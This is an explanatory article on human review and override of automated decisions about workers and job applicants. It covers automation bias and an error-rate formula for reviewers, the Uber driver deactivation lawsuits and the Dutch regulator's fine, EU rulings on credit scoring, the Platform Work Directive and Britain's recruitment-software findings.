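# Human review and override of automated decisions at work and in public services

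## What human review and override mean

Human review of automated decisions means that a person examines what software has produced about someone (a score, a ranking, a fraud flag, a notice of dismissal) and has the power to change it. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the software's recommendation. Employers use such software to sort job applicants, set pay and single out workers for discipline, and public agencies use it to assess benefit claims and look for fraud. Laws and union contracts increasingly require a person to be involved in these decisions.

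The reviewer's role and powers vary a great deal. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, found that some recent American bills call for "oversight", some call for "meaningful review" or "intervention", and some only forbid businesses to rely solely on AI. A 2025 Virginia law requires only some human involvement in critical criminal-justice decisions. A federal bill of the same year would let healthcare workers override clinical software whenever they judge that the patient's interest requires it. Khan also notes that sceptical researchers have dismissed the whole idea as "procedural theater". Whether they are right depends on what the reviewer can see and do.

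### One score, two kinds of decision

An automated decision is a decision software makes about a person that takes effect without anyone weighing the case. Decision support is software output, such as a score, rank or recommendation, that a person should weigh before deciding. The same program can be used for either.

Suppose a warehouse uses software to score workers' productivity by how many items they pack per hour. When a worker's score stays below a threshold for three weeks, the software sends a dismissal notice and closes the worker's staff account. This is an automated decision, made without a manager. A second warehouse uses the same software and threshold, but the score serves as decision support for a manager. She finds that a low-scoring worker spent two of the three weeks beside a broken conveyor, and she keeps him on. In a third warehouse, the manager gets forty alerts and clicks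 "confirm" on all of them before his first meeting. He is rubber-stamping, which means approving the output without considering whether it is right. Although he formally approved the forty dismissals, they were in effect automated decisions like those in the first warehouse.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, has long used a similar example. Its older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, describes a factory worker whose pay for each shift is set automatically from monitored output. The ICO treats that as a solely automated decision, but says a process stops being one if someone weighs and interprets the result before applying it. Its newer draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), reserves the term for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on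 a person and lack "meaningful human involvement", which means review by someone who understands the output, considers the case and has the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Uber's blocking of drivers, British hiring managers' use of candidate scores and California's proposed rules on dismissal all depend on some version of this test.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, splits the process into three stages: processing personal data, profiling the person, and deciding. In the warehouse, these are counting, scoring and dismissing. People may take part in the counting and scoring but not in the dismissal. Having a person involved in the dismissal doesn't guarantee oversight either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who is a necessary link in each decision ("in the loop") from one who watches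 the system run and can step in ("on the loop"). The manager with forty alerts is in the loop but oversees nothing. A supervisor who watches the pattern of dismissals and can halt them might provide better oversight while reviewing few individual cases.

### Three points at which a person can act

People can intervene when they design the rules, when they review a case before the outcome takes effect, and when they hear an appeal afterwards. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls these design time, run time and inspection time.

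Designers can correct errors that repeat. If the packing target ignores broken equipment, it is wrong for everybody who works at that station, and one change to the rule fixes all of those cases. Designers and their bosses can also decide against having the system at all. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this decision needs the most scrutiny. He says agencies should have to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, because a rule that just puts a person next to the algorithm lends legitimacy to tools that nobody should be using and draws attention away from the vendors and agency leaders who chose them. But designers cannot fix an individual worker's case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter on recruitment software, says that specialists who configure scoring models finish long before anyone applies for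 the job, so their work cannot alter a specific outcome.

A reviewer who sees the case before the outcome takes effect can catch the broken conveyor, or the sick leave entered as absence, while the worker still has a job. But because she reviews cases one at a time, she will find it very hard to notice a flaw that lowers every night-shift score by a few points. If she does notice it, she can only make repeated exceptions to the threshold, since she can't change it. And if the software sends her only low scores, she will never see the worker whose inflated count hides a real problem.

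An appeal adds the affected person's own account, which may be missing until then. British law gives people subject to an automated decision the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO, following European guidance, says that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that a different judge should re-examine the case. But an appeal comes after the harm, and back pay does not restore a lost flat. It also reaches only those who file, and as the same work points out, people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the software is accurate. Errors in people's favour hardly ever come up on appeal,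 since those who gain from them have no reason to complain.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the aim of oversight and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it: causal power (she can change something that matters), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and the effects of her actions), self-control (she can keep her attention on the task and carry out what she decides) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). For the warehouse manager, these deliberately abstract conditions mean having time, competence, authority, information beyond the score and freedom from punishment for disagreeing.

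Information comes first because the other conditions are of little use without it. A manager who sees only "61, threshold 65" can only agree with the score or guess. She needs the shift records, the equipment log and, ideally, the worker's explanation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that call workers in child welfare were more likely to override scores that the software had badly miscalculated, apparently because they could also use the call itself and the administrative records.

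Employers often leave out time for review, although it is easy to check. A reviewer who handles forty alerts an hour has ninety seconds for each, which may be enough to read a score but is hardly enough to call a shift supervisor. A competent reviewer knows the work and how the software fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong, so that reviewers see examples of errors before they have to find them on the job.

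Authority means that the reviewer's decision takes effect. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or input that a workplace ignores by default. A manager who can comment on a dismissal but cannot stop it has a pseudo-option.

Reviewers with real authority to override decisions are less likely to use it if doing so brings penalties or extra work. In 2019 the ICO said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding, and Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relayed this to companies. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override, but not after each approval, may let through outputs that she would otherwise have changed. A throughput target can also discourage overrides, though less visibly. Khan describes a California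 bill on critical infrastructure whose earlier version would have banned performance metrics that press workers to accept a model's recommendation. The later version kept the workers' "unimpeded authority" to override but dropped the ban, which seems to make that authority considerably weaker.

Training also cannot remove a reviewer's conflict of interest. A manager who must keep her team's packing rate up has her own reasons to want slow workers gone, so she may not be impartial when checking whether the software treated them fairly.

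### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite available evidence that it is wrong. Acting on wrong output is an error of commission, as when the manager dismisses a worker over a bad score even though the equipment log in front of her contradicts it. Missing a problem because the system raised no alert is an error of omission, as when she overlooks a safety problem on a line where every score is green. An employer who audits only the alerts will find commission errors but miss omission errors.

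Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with software that works well. After two hundred correct recommendations, it is reasonable for a reviewer to turn to other tasks, but the next recommendation may be wrong. Good software thus tends to reduce the vigilance needed to catch its rare errors.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists its sources as including confidence in one's ability to decide without help and a settled view that the system's advice is inferior. Refusing bad advice does not count as aversion. In selective adherence, the reviewer follows advice that matches her prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignores the rest, which an overall override rate can hide. For example, a manager who thinks older workers are slow accepts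 their low scores at once but looks for a broken conveyor when a younger worker scores badly. Telling her to be more sceptical of software would do little for the older workers, because she already questions low scores, but only when they belong to younger workers.

### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers fix some errors and introduce others. Let the software err at rate *e*. Let the reviewer correct a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors that remain are those she missed, *e*(1 − *d*), plus those she created, (1 − *e*)*f*:

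final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with *e* = 10%, *d* = 30% and *f* = 5%, it gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of these and leaves 70, but she also overturns 45 of the 900 that were right. The total is now 115 errors, or 11.5%, compared with 10% for the software alone. She can tell right outputs from wrong ones to some degree, since she is six times as likely to overturn a wrong one. Her review still adds errors because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones.

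Review reduces errors only if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. In a yes-or-no decision this means that more than half of all overrides must be correct. The bar rises quickly as software improves:

| Software's error rate | *d* must exceed *f* by a factor of | If *f* = 5%, *d* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 45% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 1% | 99 | impossible |

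In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was wrong, by design, in 25% of cases. Participants corrected an error in 9.7% of all trials and overturned correct advice in 20.8%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. That makes *d* about 39% and *f* about 28%, a ratio of 1.4 rather than the 3 required by the formula, and errors rose from 25% to about 36%. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the study excluded professional car dealers, so it is weak evidence of how a trained caseworker would do.

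In the same experiment, some participants saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. The second group made fewer errors (33.1% against 38.2%) because they agreed more often with a system that was right more often than they were. They also corrected a smaller share of the system's mistakes (35% against 44%), though across all the groups in the study that difference was not statistically clear. For reviewers, an explanation of how the software reached its advice is a poor substitute for more evidence about the car or worker being assessed.

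The override rate alone shows very little about the quality of human review. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which software is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Joint accuracy is 100% if every override corrects a mistake, but 33.3% if every override rejects a correct output. The ICO has said that routine agreement is a warning sign, but frequent disagreement doesn't show that review is good. Someone has to check afterwards which overrides were right, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people often cannot tell at the time.

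The formula also treats every error as equally bad, which is wrong for most decisions about people. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all proposed dismissals and the reviewer can only stop them. She stops the dismissal of 30 workers whom the company should have kept and 45 whom it had grounds to dismiss. If a wrongful dismissal does more than one and a half times the harm of keeping a poor performer, she has reduced total harm while raising the error rate. Some laws also treat the two kinds of error differently. A 2026 Washington statute that Khan describes requires a physician to review algorithmic decisions only when they would deny a healthcare benefit.

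### What review is for

Review serves dignity as well as accuracy. Many people believe that nobody should lose a job or a benefit without another person having considered them, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* describes the objection process as a means of restoring human status and dignity. Review also serves explanation, since someone who has weighed a case can give reasons for the result and answer questions about them. It serves accountability too, because it identifies a person who answers for the outcome.

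Nominal review can damage accountability. *Don't blame me* (2026) starts from the common view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she helped to cause it and understood the situation. In its study of human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those who had a meaningful choice. A reviewer in that position can still be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone," in which the worker nearest the machine absorbs responsibility for a failure of the system.

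These other purposes probably sometimes justify review that makes results less accurate, but in the worked example such review leads to fifteen more wrong outcomes per thousand, and particular people bear them. The argument from dignity seems strongest for a hearing in which the worker takes part, and is much weaker for a click by a manager the worker never meets.

### Where unions come in

Unions can act at each of the three points. Before an employer introduces a system, they can bargain over whether and how it will be used, and write the terms into a collective agreement, a binding contract on pay and working conditions. When software has produced a dismissal or a warning, they can represent the member who contests it, if necessary through grievance arbitration, in which a neutral decision-maker rules on an alleged breach of the agreement. They can also bring court cases that few individual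 workers could afford, and lobby for laws that cover people without a union. Khan finds that unions and professional associations are behind many of the bills that give workers a right to reject or override software, though broad coalitions rather than unions alone put many of these bills forward. She regards union contracts as templates for legislation because the people who write them know the workplace. Union members include both people who review software's decisions and people who are subject to them. A nurse who wants the right to overrule clinical software is defending her own professional judgement, while a warehouse worker with a low score wants a manager to judge his case, which the manager may not want to do.

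## Uber: drivers blocked by software and the union cases against it

Uber drivers get their trips through an app, so they can no longer earn from Uber if it blocks their account. Platforms call this deactivation, and it can be temporary or permanent. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that helps workers obtain their data, backed several drivers' lawsuits over deactivation in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In France, 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Their complaint led the Dutch data protection authority to announce a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026, which Uber is contesting. The lawsuits and the fine both raise the question of what Uber's staff did before a driver was blocked.

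### From a flag to a closed account

Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the main court case by the law firm BDK Advokati. It looked for patterns such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time, which *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) gives as an example of suspected "cancellation fraud". Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions needless detours that inflate the fare and trips that a driver accepts without meaning to complete.

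All of these patterns can have innocent causes. A driver might take what looks like a needless detour because a bridge is closed, or cancel four rides in half an hour because of a flat tyre, which the trip data would not show.

A fraud flag could immediately block a driver's account. Uber says its staff investigated before permanently closing any flagged account. Low ratings from passengers could also lead to a block. The Dutch regulator found that the software suspended drivers whose ratings were too low and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, which Uber denies.

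### Article 22 and a blocked driver

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article covers decisions based solely on automated processing, with no meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned.

Suppose Uber's software closes a driver's account after she cancels six rides in an hour. Closing the account is a decision, and it is solely automated if nobody examines her case. It is still solely automated if the check is merely symbolic, as the Dutch legal blog Zwenneblog (2022) notes. The consequence is serious because Uber ends its contract with her, which is a legal effect, and she loses income. In the drivers' 2023 appeal, the judges also mentioned the money the drivers had invested in their work and the possible effect on their taxi licences (Worker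 Info Exchange, *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU*, 2023).

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, Biber notes that regulators read it as a general ban that applies whether or not the driver objects. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since taken the same view. So Uber can't defend an automated closure by pointing out that the driver never asked for a human reviewer.

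The ban doesn't apply to a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Uber might invoke the contract exception by arguing that it can't run a payment system without blocking suspected fraudsters quickly. That argument is stronger for a short block while someone checks the trips than for a permanent closure, which can wait for human review. Uber would struggle to rely on consent, because a driver who has to click "accept" before she can work has little freedom to refuse.

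Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the company must at least let the driver obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. For the driver, the exceptions mostly affect when a person reviews her case. If no exception applies, a person must review it before Uber closes her account. Under the contract exception, the review may happen afterwards, if she asks for it. Britain has since replaced its own version of the article.

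### Opposite answers from the same court

The Amsterdam District Court first ruled for the drivers. They argued that Uber had accused them of fraud based on mistaken information from its technology and had failed to give them proper evidence, as Butler reported in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (2021). The court ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court ruled on 24 February 2021, but most people heard of the decision only when the court published it on 14 April.

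The order was a default judgment because Uber had not appeared to defend the case, so the judges never tested the drivers' account against the company's. The order mattered a great deal to the drivers it covered, but it is weak authority on whether Uber's review process was adequate.

In March 2021 the same court decided three contested cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company based in India. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, Uber this time explained that its software raised a fraud signal, a specialised team investigated under internal protocols, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. Based on that explanation, the court found meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim.

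Ola fared worse than Uber because the court treated Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decision-making under Article 22 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) observed that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to have the logic of such a decision explained.

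The ADCU and Worker Info Exchange objected that drivers had to prove they had been subject to automated decision-making before they could demand transparency about it, Computer Weekly reported in *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. To prove this, a driver needs the company records she is trying to obtain.

### What Uber could not show on appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding on human review for three of the four drivers in the deactivation case. Uber largely repeated its earlier account, saying that its risk team in Kraków received the software's signal and investigated by hand. It said its protocols required staff to analyse other facts and circumstances to confirm or rule out fraud, and that two employees made the final decision.

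The judges now wanted evidence that this had happened in the drivers' own cases. BDK Advokati report that Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them respond. Uber also did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarises a related judgment from the same day, reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The court concluded that Uber had not shown its staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

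Uber's own documents also weakened its case. Its privacy statement told users that it used automated decision-making to deactivate people it had identified as fraudulent. The messages to the three drivers described no specific conduct, which is hard to reconcile with a detailed investigation by two people.

The fourth driver lost his case. Uber had told him what he was accused of, and nobody disputed its statement that it had interviewed him before closing his account. The court found that the interview made it plausible that a person had really intervened. The court was examining how Uber had reached its decisions, so its ruling doesn't show that Uber was right about him and wrong about the others.

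The two courts seem to have differed mainly over proof. The District Court accepted a description of the review, while the Court of Appeal asked what the reviewers had done. If the Kraków team worked as Uber claimed, it should have had case notes and a count of the flags it had dismissed. Uber may have withheld such records, since it also argued that details of its fraud detection were trade secrets. A count of dismissed flags would have shown that a flag didn't always lead to a closed account, though not that the team judged well.

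### The right to an explanation

The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the three drivers. This duty comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to access their data and to get meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), the court expected the explanation to include the factors behind the decision and their respective weight at an aggregate level. In the Ola case, the judges added that the information must be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola could protect some secrets, but the court found a total refusal neither necessary nor proportionate.

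Metikoš calls the rulings only a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If an algorithm does most of the analysis but a person makes the final decision, the driver may have no right to learn how the algorithm worked. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. The Dutch court's reading gives companies an incentive to add a human reviewer, because doing so can remove their duty to explain the software, even though the driver may still need that explanation to find a mistake.

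In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two of the drivers. It set penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The daily sum equals about three seconds of Uber's worldwide turnover at its 2025 level, so the money alone probably put little pressure on the company.

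### The fine of August 2026

The French complaint began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, wrote to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, on the drivers' behalf. The case passed to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. It led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The AP issued its decision on deactivation on 17 August 2026 and announced it on 21 August.

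The fine covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. The AP found that Uber had broken Article 22 by temporarily blocking drivers suspected of fraud, and by temporarily and permanently blocking drivers with low ratings. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had broken Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automation. Uber has stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators.

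The Court of Appeal case concerned a different stage of the process, permanent closures for fraud. Uber had reviewers for those, though the judges doubted that their review was meaningful. The AP found that nobody reviewed the temporary fraud blocks or the rating decisions, so improving Uber's Kraków team would not necessarily change them.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. The claim about permanent deactivation contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. It also seems inconsistent with Uber's statement to another outlet, reported in The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone.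 That wording may be loose, and the evidence on each side should emerge in the appeal.

Whether a suspension had a significant effect depends partly on how long it lasted. A twenty-minute block would probably cost a driver very little, but a week without trips could leave her unable to pay the rent on her car. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, stressed that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next". Uber's current policies are not proof of what happened between 2018 and 2022.

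Uber also says that few drivers were affected, and that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, so it excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, for which the AP has published no total. The number is still small relative to the fine, which may help Uber argue for a reduction.

The size of the fine reflects Uber's size. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts this one at about 1.85% of Uber's €44.5 billion turnover in 2025. The AP did not say how the fine was divided between the automated decisions and the poor information.

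Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported in early October 2026 that there was no final court decision. The company is still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines too. Courts often reduce or overturn large GDPR fines, so Uber may pay much less, or nothing.

### When the score is the decision

Uber's reviewers made their decisions after software flagged possible fraud. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled on a similar division of work between a credit agency and a bank. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and it gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA's position was that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

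Biber describes the earlier opinion of the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges. The Advocate General argued that the score could determine the bank's answer in advance, making the bank's own step a formality. The judges agreed that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency, which understood the score, would not have made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score behind its own.

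The case involved two companies, so it is less clear how the rule applies within one, but the reasoning seems to carry over. If the staff in Kraków had little information besides the fraud signal and closed accounts because of it, the signal would in practice have determined the outcome. Agreement with the software is not enough to show this, because a reviewer who checks the trips and calls the driver before confirming a flag has relied on her own inquiry, even if she confirms nine flags in ten.

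The ruling also eases the problem Metikoš identified. If a score that people follow closely counts as an automated decision, the person scored can ask for an explanation even if an employee approved the result.

The Court of Justice said more about explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated check, had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

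A blocked driver could learn, for example, that six cancellations in an hour triggered the flag and that four would not have. She could then check whether all six really happened and explain any she had a good reason for, such as a flat tyre. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the driver's interest against the company's.

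The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may automate decisions, and would make clear that a decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. PPC Land argues that such a rule would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. Uber would have had a better argument under the contract exception, but it would still have had to inform drivers, offer them human intervention and give them a way to contest the result. The rewording was still a proposal in August 2026.

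### What the union gained by suing

Few drivers could have brought these cases alone. A driver who had just lost her income would have had to find a Dutch lawyer, understand European data law and pay for an appeal. She might not even have known her rights, since nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware that they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, according to AP research cited by PPC Land. The ADCU and Worker Info Exchange could also compare data from different drivers, which helps because a single vague fraud message reveals very little about a system.

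Ola argued that the data requests were an abuse of the drivers' rights because the union and the campaign group had helped with them. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument, so unions can use individual data rights to gather evidence for a group.

The main weakness of these lawsuits is that they are slow. In August 2020, Uber emailed one of the drivers in the 2023 case about the alleged fraud. He waited more than two and a half years for the appeal ruling, and the court then had to penalise Uber for not obeying it. The French drivers waited about six years for a fine that goes to the state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them, is preparing a class action for compensation. Social Europe's *UK gig drivers recognised as workers* argues that lawsuits are costly and often succeed too late, and that workers need rules that apply before the harm occurs.

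The Dutch union FNV asked the courts to treat Uber drivers as employees under the taxi industry's collective agreement. It won at first, but in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to give all drivers that status, as Eurofound's *Uber ruling* records. Data protection law has been useful to drivers partly because it applies whether or not they are employees.

Worker Info Exchange's international foundation has brought a collective action over how Uber sets pay and allocates trips. The Dutch court document *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak) sets out the foundation's claim that software does both without human intervention, in breach of Article 22. The court has not yet ruled on this claim. Human review is harder to picture here than in dismissal cases, because a person can examine a proposed dismissal but could not realistically check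 the price of every trip. If the foundation wins, Uber may therefore have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay.

### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which contains rules of the kind Social Europe had called for. It applies to companies that organise work through apps or websites. Member states must introduce a presumption of employment, which a platform can rebut by showing that the worker is genuinely self-employed. The directive's rules on automated management also protect self-employed people, so drivers in a case like FNV's would have that protection even if a court ruled that they were not employees.

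Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent don't exempt platforms from this rule. It covers suspensions as well as permanent closures, so Uber's practice of blocking an account as soon as the software flagged it would break the rule, however brief the block. Platforms may find this hard when fraudsters are moving money by the minute, and they will need staff on duty who can act quickly.

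The same article addresses some of the gaps in Uber's evidence. Platforms must have enough people to oversee their systems, and those people need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms must not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating how the systems affect workers. Such an evaluation could reveal a badly designed cancellation rule that no reviewer would notice from one driver's file.

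Under Article 11, the platform must give a driver a written statement of reasons no later than the day a suspension or termination takes effect. She can discuss the facts with a contact person at the platform and ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with proper reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. The drivers in Amsterdam spent years trying to obtain such reasons.

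Article 9 entitles workers' representatives to information about automated monitoring and decision systems, and Article 11 lets them request a review on a driver's behalf. Where drivers are employees, Article 13 also requires the platform to consult their representatives before it introduces such systems or changes them substantially. The representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Representatives of self-employed drivers have fewer of these rights, so the dispute over employment status still matters for collective bargaining.

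The directive doesn't expressly require a platform to hear the driver before it suspends her, although an interview was what persuaded the Court of Appeal in the fourth driver's case. A platform could employ trained staff with full authority who see only a fraud flag and approve it in seconds. A driver would then have to argue, much as the ADCU did, that no human had really taken the decision, though she would have written reasons to work from. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *The EU Platform Work Directive*, a blog post by the law firm Linklaters, notes that the presumption of employment is due by the same month.

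## British recruitment: hiring managers and candidate scores

Britain kept the GDPR's rules on automated decisions when it left the EU but has since loosened them, a change that matters a good deal to job applicants. People who take an online test for a graduate job know that software is scoring them, but they can't see whether anyone read their answers before rejecting them. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report on employers' use of such software, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions about applicants, although most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought they were not.

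### Whom the regulator asked

The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, according to the *Introduction* to its report. It met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. It decided that 16 of the 37 (not necessarily the 16 it had met) were probably making solely automated decisions. All of those 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

That is 43% of the group, but it is weak evidence about British employers in general, because the ICO looked for likely users of the software. It found them partly through customer stories on vendors' websites, then checked their privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. Taking part was voluntary and the ICO did not audit anyone, so it may have missed some cases. It did not study outcomes either, so the report does not show how many good applicants were rejected. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals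 by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells to recruiters, so its figure is only rough support.

Employers mostly used the software early in the hiring process, for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate schemes, where CVs are short. The ICO's *Key findings* describe tools that score CVs, written answers and behavioural games, and some that predict personality from how people speak in video interviews.

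### Red, amber and green

Employers said the scoring was decision support, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and manually chose who went through. But employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

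In the paper's case study, a tool asks every applicant the same questions and marks each applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read anyone's answers and is trained to review all the scores.

The hiring manager starts with the applicants rated green. She reads their answers, weighs them against the score and decides whom to invite, so a person has made these decisions. She opens only some of the amber files. An amber applicant gets a human decision only if she opens his file, and he has no way of knowing whether she did. She glances at the red applicants and rejects them. The Information Commissioner's Office counts these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button and could have read every answer.

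This is a bad way to distribute a reviewer's attention. Reading the green files can expose applicants whom the software overrated, but it can't help a capable applicant who scored red because she misunderstood a question. She has the most to gain from review. In the earlier formula, *d* is close to zero for people the software underrated.

In the ICO's example of adequate review, the tool also ranks applicants on their answers. The recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and responses, weighs the tool's recommendations and has other evidence, such as CVs, before deciding on each person. The software could be identical in both examples. An employer that claims to work this way would still benefit from keeping notes of its reviews, since Uber lost to three drivers because it lacked evidence of human review.

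The ICO does not count work done before anyone applies as human involvement in the decision. This includes recruiters choosing how much weight to give to traits such as adaptability or resourcefulness, and psychologists helping to build the test. Some employers might answer that this work already puts their judgement into the score. A manager may have good reasons to make resourcefulness worth 30% of the score, but setting that weight does not check whether the test measured a particular applicant's resourcefulness correctly. Shoosmiths similarly say that a result is still automated even if a person determines what data goes into the system.

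The ICO is more lenient about "kill questions", yes-or-no questions that filter out people who lack, say, the right to work in Britain. It says the filter applies a fixed rule without analysing anyone, so there is no "decision" for the law to regulate. That seems sensible for a legal requirement, but less so for skills the employer merely considers essential. An applicant who is unsure whether her foreign diploma counts may tick "no" and be rejected without any of the safeguards that a low scorer should get.

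### Articles 22A to 22D

When the ICO began its inquiry, Britain still had the old Article 22, with the same general ban and exceptions that Uber's drivers relied on. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so a rejection from January 2026 still falls under the old ban.

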